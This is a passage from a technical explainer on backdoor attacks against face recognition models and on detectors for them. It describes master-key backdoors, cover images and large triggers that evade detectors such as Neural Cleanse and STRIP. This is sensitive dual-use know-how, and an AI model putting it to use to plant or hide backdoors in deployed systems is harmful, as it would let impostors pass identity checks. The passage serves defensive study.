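| | Everybody | Lee with the trigger, taken for Atkinson | Lee without the trigger | Atkinson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Working backdoor** | 86.00% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
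| **Lee forgotten** | 85.99% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The second model identifies every photo of Lee as Atkinson, with or without the checkerboard. Its attack success rate is perfect and its overall accuracy barely changes, but the trigger has no effect because the model has merged the two identities. Anyone who tested it with an ordinary photo of Lee would notice. If it had stopped recognising Atkinson instead, the real Atkinson could no longer get in and might complain.

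Unnervik often saw this during training. Models that failed usually had a low attack success rate or low accuracy on the impostor or the victim, and some alternated between the two problems. One likely reason is that a model that ignores the checkerboard can get either Lee's original photos or their poisoned copies right.

Papers that report only two measures may therefore overstate how well their attacks work. A detector that catches a crude backdoor may still miss one that leaves both people recognisable.

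All four measures still have a weakness as tests of open-set recognition, because Unnervik computed them from labels, using new photos of people who were in the training data. A plot of the embeddings from one successful model, with James Taylor as the impostor and Regina King as the victim, shows Taylor's triggered photos moving away from his ordinary ones and towards King's. But when Unnervik and colleagues examined more models that had passed the test, they found some whose triggered embeddings did not land where the victim's were. The share of the 240 models that would let an impostor through a real gate may therefore be below 39%.

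### A loss designed for open-set backdoors

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoor attacks built for closed-set models work well in simple classification but poorly when the model is used for open-set recognition. They tested several well-known face recognition models with digital and physical triggers.

In these tests, the models learned to distinguish 5 to 100 people before the researchers compared embeddings. The researchers tested one ArcFace model, whose trigger was a hat, at a false match rate of one in 1,000. After training on five people, it failed to match 97.9% of ordinary pairs of photos of the same person, and 72.8% of the triggered photos failed to match the victim. With 100 people, these figures fell to 41.0% and 26.4%. Even the model trained on 100 people would reject too many legitimate users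 to be deployed, so this kind of attack poses little threat.

The improvement between 5 and 100 people suggests that the short list was a large part of the problem. A model can learn to separate five faces without learning what distinguishes faces in general. The result is good evidence that success on a short list is a poor guide to open-set recognition, but it doesn't show that open-set models resist poisoning. Unnervik trained models on 10,575 people with the ArcFace loss, and ordinary poisoning worked in a good share of them.

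Voth and colleagues also propose a loss function, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, to make open-set backdoors more effective. One of them, Dane, described the idea earlier in a bachelor thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023). One part of the loss keeps the model's behaviour normal when there is no trigger, and the other teaches it the malicious behaviour when there is one. This lets the attacker work on each goal directly, whereas ordinary poisoning relies on a wrong label to achieve both through the same loss.

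Dane calls the method highly effective and, like the later paper, presents it as a basis for developing defences against realistic attacks. The two works share authors, so they don't confirm each other independently. The attacker must control the training to use a new loss, so someone who only contributes photos can't carry out the attack. This requirement doesn't protect a company that downloads a finished model, though.

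### One face that matches everybody

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to choose the victim before the model is finished. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) removes this restriction with a backdoor that lets one person pass as anyone enrolled in the system, including people who enrol after the attack. The trigger is the impostor's own face, so the impostor doesn't have to wear anything or add anything to the picture.

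The attacked system uses a Siamese network, which learns how to compare embeddings instead of using a fixed formula such as cosine similarity. Its two identical branches each turn one photo into an embedding, a list of 1,792 numbers. The network takes the absolute difference between the two lists, number by number, and passes it through two further layers that output the probability that the photos show the same person. Anything above 0.5 is a match. An attacker can poison the examples from which these last two layers learn.

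The training data contained more than 20 million pairs of photos, half showing the same person and half showing different people. In a small share of the pairs, the researchers replaced one photo with a photo of the impostor and labelled the pair "same person". They kept the branches fixed and trained only the last two layers, so the backdoor was in the part that compares faces. Three members of the team took turns as the impostor. The researchers used ten photos of each for training and three new ones, from different cameras and in different light, for the test.

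None of the people in the test set had appeared in the training data, which makes this a genuine open-set experiment. Here are the results for 5,749 enrolled people from LFW, a public collection of face photos:

| Poisoned pairs | Success with one attempt | Success within three attempts | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 94.5% |
| **1%** | 56–79% | 84–86% | 93.5–94.3% |
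| **2%** | 82–97% | 95–99% | 93.1–94.3% |
| **3%** | 85–98% | 99% | 93.2–94.4% |

With 3% of the pairs poisoned, the impostor could pass as almost anyone within three attempts, and accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by at most about 1.4 percentage points. The lowest success rate at that poisoning level, 85%, came from a photo taken from the side, because most training photos showed the impostor from the front. A second test on frames from YouTube videos gave similar success rates.

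This attack needs full control of the training, and it exploits the trained comparison. It would be hard to achieve in a system that compares embeddings by cosine similarity, because the embeddings of different people are nearly perpendicular and a single embedding can't be close to many perpendicular ones at once. With two people, the closest it can be to both is 45° from each. That is a cosine distance of 1 − cos 45° = 0.29, which already exceeds a threshold of 0.25. With 100 people, the smallest possible distance to all of them is 0.90. This agrees with the low success rate of the earlier attempt to build one trigger that matches many honest users.

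An operator can therefore guard against a master key simply by using a fixed formula to compare embeddings, but this doesn't help against a backdoor with one chosen victim.

### What the defender can't search

The open-set setting takes away several things that a detector might rely on:

- **A list of outputs.** Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, goes through the names a model can output and searches for a small pattern that leads to each one. An open-set model outputs 512 numbers and no names.
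- **A known victim.** The victim may enrol after the defender has finished checking the model. The master key works on such people, and so does the weight editing by Zehavi and colleagues if the attacker has photos of them.
- **The training data.** The developer may keep it confidential or may no longer have it, and the poisoned photos are the part a dishonest supplier would leave out.
- **A visible reaction.** With a one-to-one backdoor, the defender can try the right pattern on thousands of faces and see only correct matches.

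Suppose a defender somehow obtains the full list of 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace and searches for a trigger by brute force. If anybody can activate the backdoor, the defender can use photos of any people and only has to try each possible victim once. If only one impostor can activate it, the defender has to try every possible impostor with every possible victim. There are 10,575 possible impostors and 10,574 possible victims for each. The order matters because a backdoor that lets Lee pass as Atkinson is different from one that lets Atkinson pass as Lee.

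| Backdoor | Searches | Time at one minute per search |
|---|---|---|
| **All-to-one** | 10,575 | About 7 days |
| **One-to-one** | 10,575 × 10,574 = 111,820,050 | About 213 years |

The minute is an illustrative assumption, but the ratio between the two rows doesn't depend on it. A hundred computers would still need more than two years for the second search. Unnervik and colleagues note that the work grows with the number of people for an all-to-one backdoor and with the square of that number for a one-to-one backdoor. They expect this to make such searches impractical beyond a few thousand people.

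Even this calculation underestimates the defender's task, because it assumes that both the impostor and the victim are among the 10,575 people. With a master key, the impostor could be a stranger whose face the defender has never seen.

### Which of these obstacles can a better detector avoid?

The list is missing mostly because of how researchers built the current detectors. Unnervik writes that methods which reconstruct triggers, as published, don't suit open-set models. A defender could make a new list by collecting photos of many people and using their embeddings as targets, then search for a pattern that moves other faces close to one of these targets. A supplier could also hand over the classification layer instead of throwing it away.

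For an all-to-one backdoor, the defender might not need to specify a target or know the victim. The trigger moves everyone's embeddings to roughly the same place, so a search could look for any small pattern that makes different people's embeddings similar. This is possible in principle, but searching through 512 continuous numbers may produce many false alarms that searching through names would not.

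How much an unknown victim matters depends on the attack and the operator. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker needs the victim's label, so the victim has to be in the training data. Other attacks don't require this, but some operators know who has enrolled. A company with 200 employees could check all 39,800 ordered pairs among them in about four weeks, at a minute each, and repeat part of the check whenever someone joins. This would catch an employee who wants to pass as a colleague, but not an outsider who wants to do the same. A border gate has no such list, because the next traveller may be new to the system.

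Missing training data is a practical problem that also affects closed-set models. A customer could require the dataset by contract, but as Unnervik points out, the customer cannot verify that it is complete, and an attacker can edit the model's weights without changing the dataset. Sharing the data would therefore help against a careless supplier who trained on somebody else's poisoned photos, but much less against a dishonest one.

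If a model with a one-to-one backdoor really behaves normally for everyone but the impostor, no test that feeds it images before deployment can reveal the backdoor without the impostor's face or something very close to it. This is the most fundamental obstacle for such tests. Even a defender who knew the exact trigger and tried it on 1,000 of the 10,575 people would have less than a one in ten chance of including the impostor. Open-set recognition makes this worse because the impostor can be anyone, but a closed-set model with a long list of people has the same problem.

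It is less clear how silent these backdoors are in practice. In Unnervik's experiments, the poisoned photos showed the trigger, a checkerboard on the cheek, only on the impostor. The model was therefore never trained to recognise other people correctly when they wear the trigger, and none of his four measures tests whether it does. If the trigger also moved other people's embeddings part of the way towards the victim's, a defender could look for that smaller movement with one search per victim, which would take about a week instead of 213 years. An attacker who controls the training could prevent this by adding correctly labelled photos of other people wearing the trigger.

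So far, there is little direct evidence on how well existing detectors work with embeddings. Of the eleven methods that Unnervik and colleagues compare, only their own had an explicit open-set evaluation. One of the others uses the model's weights rather than its outputs, so it doesn't need a fixed list of identities. Raj and colleagues' more recent method for identifying triggers was also tested on a closed-set model. Methods without an open-set evaluation may still work on open-set models, but users can't assume that the published detection rates will carry over.

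A detector can also avoid searching for pairs, either by looking for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights or by waiting until an impostor with the right face shows the camera the right trigger.

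## Can poisoned images be caught in the training set or at the camera?

Poisoned images can be caught if the trigger is crude. The best-known detectors assume that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture, which is true of most all-to-one backdoors. They do much worse on one-to-one backdoors, where the impostor's face matters as well as the trigger. Methods that check the training set don't help a customer who downloads a finished model without its training data.

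### Activation clustering

A neural network processes an image in layers, and the numbers that each layer outputs are its activations. Suppose a backdoored model labels two photos "Rowan Atkinson". One shows Atkinson, and the other shows Bruce Lee with a checkerboard. The label is the same, but the model has reached it from different features, so the activations may differ too. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this idea into a check of the training set:

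1. Train the model on the suspect dataset.
2. Run every training image through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before classification. In a face recognition model, these are usually the embedding.
3. Group the activations by label, so that everything labelled "Atkinson" is together.
4. Compress each list of activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are many dimensions.
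5. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even for a person whose photos are all clean. The researchers tried three ways to decide whether a class was poisoned, the simplest of which was to compare the sizes of its clusters. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poisoned images split 15 to 85. But one clean class split 30 to 70, and a class with 30% poisoned images split 29 to 71, so you can't tell these two classes apart by size alone.

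Another way is to compute the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the two clusters are. No clean class scored above 0.11. Most poisoned classes scored higher, but two scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The most reliable way was to train a new model without the suspicious cluster, then use it to label the images in that cluster. The images are probably genuine if the new model labels them "Atkinson" and probably poisoned if it labels most of them "Lee". This gave the right answer in every test, but it requires training the model again.

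With 10% of the images in each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and film reviews. The method needs no trusted data, which helps a developer who has collected photos from the web.

These results are early, though, and none are on faces. The traffic sign experiments also used a lot of poisoned images, at least 15% of a class, because the researchers couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% or less.

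### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for an outlying direction instead of a second cluster. For each label, the developer takes the list of activations r for every image and subtracts the average r̄. They then find the direction v in which the images vary the most. Each image i gets a score:

scoreᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

A high score means the image lies far from the average along that direction. The developer estimates the maximum number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains the model from scratch. This should work because the trigger is strong evidence for the label, so training amplifies its effect on the activations, and the poisoned images then stretch the class's activations in one direction.

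Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles with 5,000 images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images, and in 14 of 16 main experiments at most ten of these remained after the removal. A developer doesn't have to find every poisoned image to stop an attack. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, close to the 1.2% of a clean model.

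*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) builds on the method by applying it to models that process program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

### Why a few poisoned photos can stay hidden

Both methods depend on the poisoned photos standing out from the victim's other photos. Here is an invented example with 100 photos under Atkinson's name. The ordinary photos vary mostly with the pose of his head, and the variance in that direction is 4. In another direction they vary less, with a variance of 1, but the trigger moves the poisoned photos 7 units along it. If a share ε of the photos is poisoned, the variance in the trigger's direction is

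1 + ε(1 − ε) × 7²

| Poisoned photos out of 100 | Variance due to pose | Variance in the trigger's direction | Direction that the method picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 1.96 | Pose |
| **5** | 4 | 3.33 | Pose |
| **10** | 4 | 5.41 | Trigger |

The poisoned photos are equally far from the others in all three rows. They lie seven standard deviations away along the trigger's direction, so anyone who knew that direction would spot them. But when there are two or five poisoned photos, spectral signatures picks the direction of the pose instead and discards photos of Atkinson looking sideways. K-means has a similar problem, since splitting the ordinary photos in half can reduce the overall spread more than separating two outliers.

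Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if the average poisoned image is at least σ√(6/ε) away from the average clean one, where ε is the fraction of the class that is poisoned and σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. The required distance is 7.7σ if 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ if 1% is. The attack with 57 poisoned photos described earlier would be near the 10% case, and the one with five photos near the 1% case. The method may also work at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't cover them.

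Face datasets are also at a disadvantage because they have few images per person. For the proof to apply to a real dataset, the number of images per class has to grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by ε. With 512-dimensional embeddings and 10% poison, that ratio is 5,120, before any constant factors. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, while CASIA-WebFace, the celebrity dataset from the previous section, has about 50 per person.

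Even a large share of poisoned images can go undetected if they closely resemble clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) made poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the victim's class and carry the correct label. They tested spectral signatures with 100 poisoned images among 800, telling the detector which class to check and letting it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half.

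Clean images can also look suspicious. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on patterns that act like triggers in models nobody has attacked. The silhouette scores of clean sets and sets with triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher. This is harder than the task the method was built for, because no one had planted these patterns in the training data.

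### Cover images

A one-to-one backdoor makes the poisoned photos harder to separate, particularly if the attacker trains the model to ignore the trigger on everyone else. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this just by adding images to the training data. Its experiments mainly used a dataset of 43 types of traffic sign, with one type standing in for the impostor.

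They first poisoned images of a single sign in the ordinary way. The resulting backdoor was far from one-to-one, since the trigger misled the model on 55–67% of images across all types of sign. This helps answer the previous section's question of how silent such backdoors are. At least on traffic signs, a backdoor trained on one "impostor" often works on other signs too, so a defender who tried the trigger on them would see it.

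The researchers then added cover images, which show other signs with the trigger but have correct labels, so the model had to learn to respond to the trigger only on the chosen sign. With poisoned images making up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%, the trigger misled the model on 12.1% of images of other signs. With 1% cover images, this fell to 4.7%, while the attack success rate stayed at 97–98%. For faces, the cover images would be the correctly labelled photos of other people mentioned in the previous section. Even an outsider who contributes to a dataset could supply them.

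Cover images also force the model to use the sign's own features along with the trigger, so the activations of poisoned images mix with those of ordinary ones. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored models and found that activation clustering could not cleanly separate the attacked class from the others. They argue that the spectral signatures method fails for the same reason, but they don't publish the figures.

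### SCAn and Beatrix

Tang and colleagues' own detector, SCAn, compares each class with all the others. It treats the activations of an image as the sum of two parts:

activations = identity + variation

The identity part is the same for all photos of one person. The variation part covers differences such as pose, lighting and expression, and SCAn assumes it follows the same pattern for everyone. A smile, for example, should shift Lee's activations in much the same way as Atkinson's. SCAn learns the normal variation from a set of clean images. For each person, it then tests statistically whether two identities under the same name explain the photos much better than one identity with normal variation. If they do, it reports the class as poisoned.

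The invented example shows why this can help. Spectral signatures picked the pose direction because its variance of 4 was the largest. SCAn would estimate from other people's photos that the normal variance is 4 for pose and 1 in the other direction. With only two poisoned photos, the variance in that second direction is 1.96, almost double the normal value.

This defense needs clean data. Tang and colleagues tried clean sets between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set. For CASIA-WebFace, 1% would be about 5,000 photos that someone would have to confirm are clean. The defender also needs the training data and white-box access to the model's activations.

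Tang and colleagues report that SCAn detects both ordinary poisoning and their new attack. They designed it with face recognition in mind, and they included a face dataset, MegaFace, in their experiments. But the assumption about variation may not hold for every person. Someone photographed over many years, first clean-shaven and later with a beard, could look like two people under one name and set off a false alarm.

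Beatrix, a later detector, checks which neurons activate together. Suppose two neurons respond to clean photos of Atkinson with values between 0 and 10, but never strongly at the same time. A photo that produces 10 and 10 is normal for each neuron separately, but the combination is unusual. Beatrix captures such combinations in a Gram matrix, a table of the products of pairs of activations. The product for this photo is 100, while for clean photos it stays near 0. The defender needs clean images of each class to learn which products are normal, which is hard when the classes are thousands of people.

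### Blending the live image

At the camera, STRIP checks for a trigger by blending the incoming image with many randomly chosen clean ones and recording the model's prediction for each blend. The predictions should vary if the face belongs to an honest traveller, but if the image contains an all-to-one trigger, the model should keep predicting the victim's identity.

STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when a model is sure of its answer and high when it is unsure:

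entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability the model assigns to person k. With four people on the list, the entropy is 0.24 if the probabilities are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and 2 if each is 25%. An image whose blends have unusually low entropy is suspicious. The defender needs only black-box access, some clean images and several extra runs of the model for each traveller.

Suppose that the backdoor works only for Lee. Blending his photo with somebody else's weakens the checkerboard, but it also obscures his face. The blended image no longer has the combination of face and checkerboard that activates the backdoor, so the model's predictions may vary as they would for an honest traveller. STRIP could still catch him if it blended his photo with other photos of him, but when it chooses 100 images from 10,575 people, the chance that any of them shows Lee is less than 1%.

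Tang and colleagues' tests support this explanation. On their traffic signs, the entropies of triggered and ordinary images overlapped. The overlap was smaller on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so STRIP is likely to do worse as the list of people grows. They also gave STRIP an unrealistic advantage by supplying the type of sign that activated the backdoor and blending only with images of that type. Even then, STRIP had a false alarm rate of 54.2% when set to catch 95% of the triggered images. At a border gate with 10,000 travellers a day, that rate would produce more than 5,000 false alarms daily.

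A further problem is that embedding models output no probabilities, so there is no entropy to calculate. A defender could adapt the idea, for example at a border gate, by blending the live photo with other faces and checking whether the result still matches the passport photo. A match that survives the loss of half the face would be suspicious. This check might catch an all-to-one trigger, but it would miss a one-to-one backdoor for the same reason as before. Model pairing, another run-time check, compares embeddings directly, and Unnervik and colleagues designed it for both kinds of backdoor.

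### Moving the suspicious region

SentiNet tries to isolate the trigger by finding the part of the image that contributed most to the model's decision. It cuts out that part and pastes it onto a set of clean images. If the model then gives most of those images the same label, the pasted part may be a trigger.

A large patch could also change the prediction just by covering the face. SentiNet therefore pastes meaningless noise over the same area as a comparison. If the model's confidence stays high with the noise but its prediction changes with the suspicious part, covering the face can't explain the change.

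The one-to-one backdoor defeats this test too. Lee's checkerboard has no effect on other people's photos, so it looks as harmless as any other piece of an image. Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact trigger, which it would normally have to find, but the triggered images still ended up among the ordinary ones.

SentiNet may miss triggers on faces even when the backdoor is all-to-one. The experiments with worn objects showed that triggers work best in the middle of the face. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, the noise SentiNet uses for comparison covers the eyes, which may lower the model's confidence. SentiNet could then classify the sunglasses as something that only hides the face and let the image through.

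SentiNet also has to be adapted for embeddings, since the pasted images no longer receive a label. The defender could instead check whether the pasted region moves different faces towards the same embedding. They would need white-box access, because SentiNet uses the model's internal values to find the important region.

### Asking a vision-language model

Another option is to inspect the image itself, without using the recognition model. A vision-language model can describe images, so it might detect a sticker on someone's cheek. *From Detection to Correction* proposes a system called TrueBiometric, which prompts five such models from 2025 to look for suspicious artefacts that might be a backdoor trigger and describe their type, appearance and location. The researchers read each answer and recorded it as "clean" or "poisoned". The system flagged an image if at least three of the five models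 found something.

This check works for both one-to-one and all-to-one backdoors and doesn't need class probabilities, because it doesn't use the recognition model. It can screen a training set or a live image.

The researchers tested 100 images from each of two face datasets, PubFig and LFW. PubFig contributed 90 clean images and 10 poisoned ones, and LFW 83 and 17. These are the errors:

| Model | PubFig: false alarms | PubFig: missed | LFW: false alarms | LFW: missed |
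|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok-3** | 12 | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 35 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 43 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **ChatGPT (o4-mini-high)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **ChatGPT (GPT-4.1)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Majority vote** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The vote caught all 27 poisoned faces, but GPT-4.1 did better on its own, with no errors. Voting helps most when models make different mistakes, but here Grok, Gemini and Claude all flagged the same five clean PubFig images and outvoted the two ChatGPT models.

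Twenty-seven triggers are too few to establish a low miss rate. A system that missed one in ten would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 27. The system also raised false alarms on 6 of 173 clean faces, or 3.5%, which would mean about 350 a day at the same border gate.

A bigger concern is that the triggers were easy to see. They were patches and make-up, and the prompt mentions patches, stickers, lipstick, blush and eyeshadow. One of the two attacks was the hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues. In its original form, the poisoned training images look ordinary and the patch appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor, but the images in this test appear to have shown the patch.

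Real glasses or a real moustache would be much harder for such a system or an anti-spoofing check to catch. Newer vision-language models may be better at spotting subtle edits, but they can't identify a particular pair of glasses as a trigger. Prompting them to flag all glasses would mean stopping a large share of honest travellers.

The paper doesn't give a price or processing time per image. It describes the method as low-cost because the work grows only in proportion to the number of images, but it also lists delays, rate limits and privacy constraints with commercial models. At five queries per image, CASIA-WebFace would need about 2.5 million queries, and the border gate would need 50,000 a day. The gate's operator would also be sending every traveller's face to several outside companies.

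### Neutralising the trigger with noise

TrueBiometric also tries to repair the images it flags. The researchers first prompted the vision-language models to remove the triggers, but the models refused or returned faulty images, some with the wrong facial features. They then used a method that normally creates adversarial examples. It changes the pixels in 200 small steps, each of which makes a classifier more likely to give the image its correct label. It also limits how much any pixel can change.

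This produced the correct label for every flagged poisoned image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the largest pixel change in an image averaged 0.22 on PubFig and 0.33 on LFW, although the changes were concentrated in parts of the picture.

The procedure is less useful than its perfect score suggests, because it needs the correct label and a classifier trained only on clean data. Someone who has such a classifier could use it for recognition and avoid the backdoor. The same kind of noise can also push an image towards almost any label, so a correct label afterwards doesn't prove that the trigger no longer works on the backdoored model.

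If the labels in a training set are right, the system can correct each image towards its label. At a border gate, it has no confirmed label, because it still has to establish who the traveller is. If it used the name on the passport, the correction would make an impostor look more like the victim.

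## Can the trigger be recovered by probing the model?

A defender can often recover the trigger if it is a small patch that works on anybody's face. With the finished model and some clean photos, the defender can search for a small change to the picture that makes the model identify many people as the same person. If a very small change is enough, it is probably the trigger or something that works like it. The search is less reliable for triggers that cover the whole picture or vary with the face. It is also unlikely to find a one-to-one backdoor, because the trigger doesn't affect most people.

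### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to find all-to-one triggers, which make a model identify anyone as the same person. Making a clean model identify everyone as Rowan Atkinson would require changing a large part of every photo, but if the model has a backdoor that links a checkerboard pattern to him, adding the checkerboard is enough. The defender therefore measures, for each person the model can identify, the smallest change that makes it identify everyone as that person.

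The search uses the same formula for a triggered photo x′ as before, but now both the mask m and the pattern p are unknown. For a possible victim t, the defender's computer adjusts them to minimise

L(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean photos x. The first term is small when the model f labels the altered photos as t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of all the values in the mask, so a fully replaced pixel counts as 1 and a half-replaced one as ½. The number λ sets how heavily size counts. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the photos.

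Without the penalty on size, the search would succeed on any model, because the defender could paste Atkinson's whole face over every photo. The defender therefore looks for a person whose pattern is much smaller than everyone else's.

### An example of the outlier test

Here are invented sizes for a model with seven people:

| Person | Size of the pattern | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
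|---|---|---|---|
| **Atkinson** | 30 | 66 | 4.0 |
| **Anna** | 85 | 11 | 0.7 |
| **Ben** | 92 | 4 | 0.2 |
| **Carla** | 96 | 0 | 0.0 |
| **David** | 100 | 4 | 0.2 |
| **Eva** | 108 | 12 | 0.7 |
| **Frank** | 115 | 19 | 1.2 |

The median size is 96, and the median of the distances from it is 11. Multiplying 11 by 1.4826 gives 16.3, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Each person's anomaly index is their distance from the median divided by 16.3. The test flags anyone with an index above 2 whose pattern is smaller than the median, so it flags Atkinson.

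The test uses medians because one extreme value barely affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, Atkinson's index would be only 2.3, since his small pattern increases the spread. The test also depends on the attacker choosing a small trigger. If Atkinson's pattern had a size of 75, his index would be 1.3 and the test would not flag him.

### Results on face models

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four of the six recognised faces, from lists of 65 to 2,622 people. The anomaly index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. This separated the two groups perfectly, but six backdoored models are too few to establish a low miss rate, and the only triggers tested were squares or a watermark covering roughly 1–7% of the picture.

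In the model with 1,283 people, the test flagged the victim and 23 others. If the values followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of people, or 29, would fall below the test's cutoff. So even when the test correctly rejects a model, the defender may not be able to tell who the victim is.

The recovered pattern doesn't always look like the attacker's trigger. In the four models with poisoned training data, it appeared in the right place with roughly the right shape. In one of the two trojaned models, the attacker's square had a size of 3,481, while the recovered pattern had a size of 311 and lay elsewhere in the picture. Both activated the backdoor, so a guard watching only for the recovered pattern could miss the attacker's trigger.

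The recovered pattern is still useful for repairing the model. The researchers took a tenth of the clean training photos, added the pattern to a fifth of those without changing the names, and trained the model on the whole sample once. In the model with 1,283 people, the attack success rate of the original trigger fell from 97.2% to 6.7%, with no loss of accuracy. Retraining on clean photos alone left it at 95.1%, so users who only fine-tune a downloaded model on their own photos may not remove the backdoor.

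### The cost of searching every name

The search took 14.6 seconds per person on the 1,283-person model, so checking everyone took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. A full check of the larger models, with 2,622 people, could take 17 days.

Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced the search time by stopping each search early, since the ranking of the people with the smallest patterns settles after about ten rounds. They then completed the search only for the 100 most suspicious people and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This took 1.3 hours and still found the victim.

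*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) trains one network to generate a pattern for any name the defender enters, instead of running a separate search for each name. It doesn't need clean photos, because it first reconstructs stand-in images from the model's outputs. It made no errors on five backdoored models and their clean versions, including two face models with 2,622 people. Chen, Fu and colleagues report that it ran 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on those two face models, though it was slower on models with 10 or 43 classes.

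The DeepInspect paper describes its method as black-box, but the method needs the model's probability for each name, which an embedding model doesn't output. It also trains its generator by gradient descent, which normally requires access to the model's internal values or many extra queries to estimate them. A customer of an online face recognition service may therefore find it harder to use than the term "black-box" suggests.

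Neither method solves one-to-one backdoors. Guo and colleagues note that trigger-reconstruction methods assume the trigger works on images from any class. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching every pair of impostor and victim instead, which worked on a backdoored model that recognizes the ten handwritten digits. On their 1,283-person face model, this search would take about nine months instead of 5.2 hours. They mention a faster way to divide up the pairs but leave its evaluation to future work.

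### Large triggers and multiple victims

An attacker who knows about the outlier test can try to evade it with a larger trigger. On a traffic sign model with 43 classes, Neural Cleanse stopped working once a square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture. On the face model with 1,283 people, it could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that with more classes, it takes a larger change to make the model identify everyone as one particular person, so a large trigger still stands out. More classes also make the search slower.

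A pattern blended across the whole picture at 20% strength has the same size, by this measure, as a solid patch covering 20% of the picture. The search could therefore find such a faint trigger on a model that recognizes many people, but these size tests used solid squares, so they don't show whether it would.

The attacker can also plant separate backdoors for many victims, so that small patterns no longer stand out. On the 1,283-person model, the outlier test still worked with up to 375 victims, and the attacks themselves became less reliable beyond about 200.

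Other researchers have found Neural Cleanse less dependable. In Chen, Fu and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, it missed triggers of 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels. They ran it on reconstructed images instead of clean photos, which may explain why it missed a size that it had detected in the original tests. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) also calls the method unstable and says its settings need careful tuning for each dataset, model and type of trigger, but a defender can't tune them to a trigger they have never seen.

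### Finding an object that someone can wear

Neural Cleanse may recover a cluster of coloured pixels, which reveals little about what an impostor would wear. Raj and colleagues add a second stage to turn the pattern into an object. Their paper went online in 2025, but the newest works it cites are from 2020, so the experiments were probably done several years earlier.

The first stage searches for a raw pattern v to add to the photos. It minimises

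L(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · |v|

The total variation, TV(v), measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Penalising it produces smooth areas of colour with few edges, which look more like a hat or a pair of glasses. The last term keeps the pattern small.

In the second stage, the defender compares the raw pattern with 50 pictures of sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and false moustaches. The method finds the position and size at which each object best matches the pattern, then pastes the object onto clean photos. It ranks the objects by attack success rate, which is how often the model outputs the victim's name.

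The researchers trained 50 backdoored networks, each with a different object as its trigger. The defender's collection contained similar objects but not the same ones, such as a different model of red sunglasses. As a baseline, they pasted every object at many positions and sizes without using a raw pattern. An object counted as correct if its type and colour matched the attacker's:

| Test | Correct object in the top five, two-stage search | Correct object in the top five, brute force |
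|---|---|---|
| **50 candidate objects** | 74% | 56% |
| **The same 50 plus 101 unrelated objects** | 68% | 38% |
| **Triggers made of two objects worn together** | 20% | 0% |

The raw pattern helps most when the collection is large, which matters because a real defender wouldn't know what to include. For two-object triggers, the method usually identified the wrong objects, but the combinations it found still activated the backdoor 89% of the time on average.

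These figures apply only when the defender already knows the victim. To test whether a network had a backdoor, the researchers searched for an object for every name and raised an alarm if any object worked on more than 80% of photos. In repeated tests with ten backdoored and ten clean networks, the miss rate was 6% and the false alarm rate was 50%. If one downloaded model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one alarm in fifty would be real. The method could help an investigator who already suspects a model, but it is a poor acceptance test.

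### Natural shortcuts in clean models

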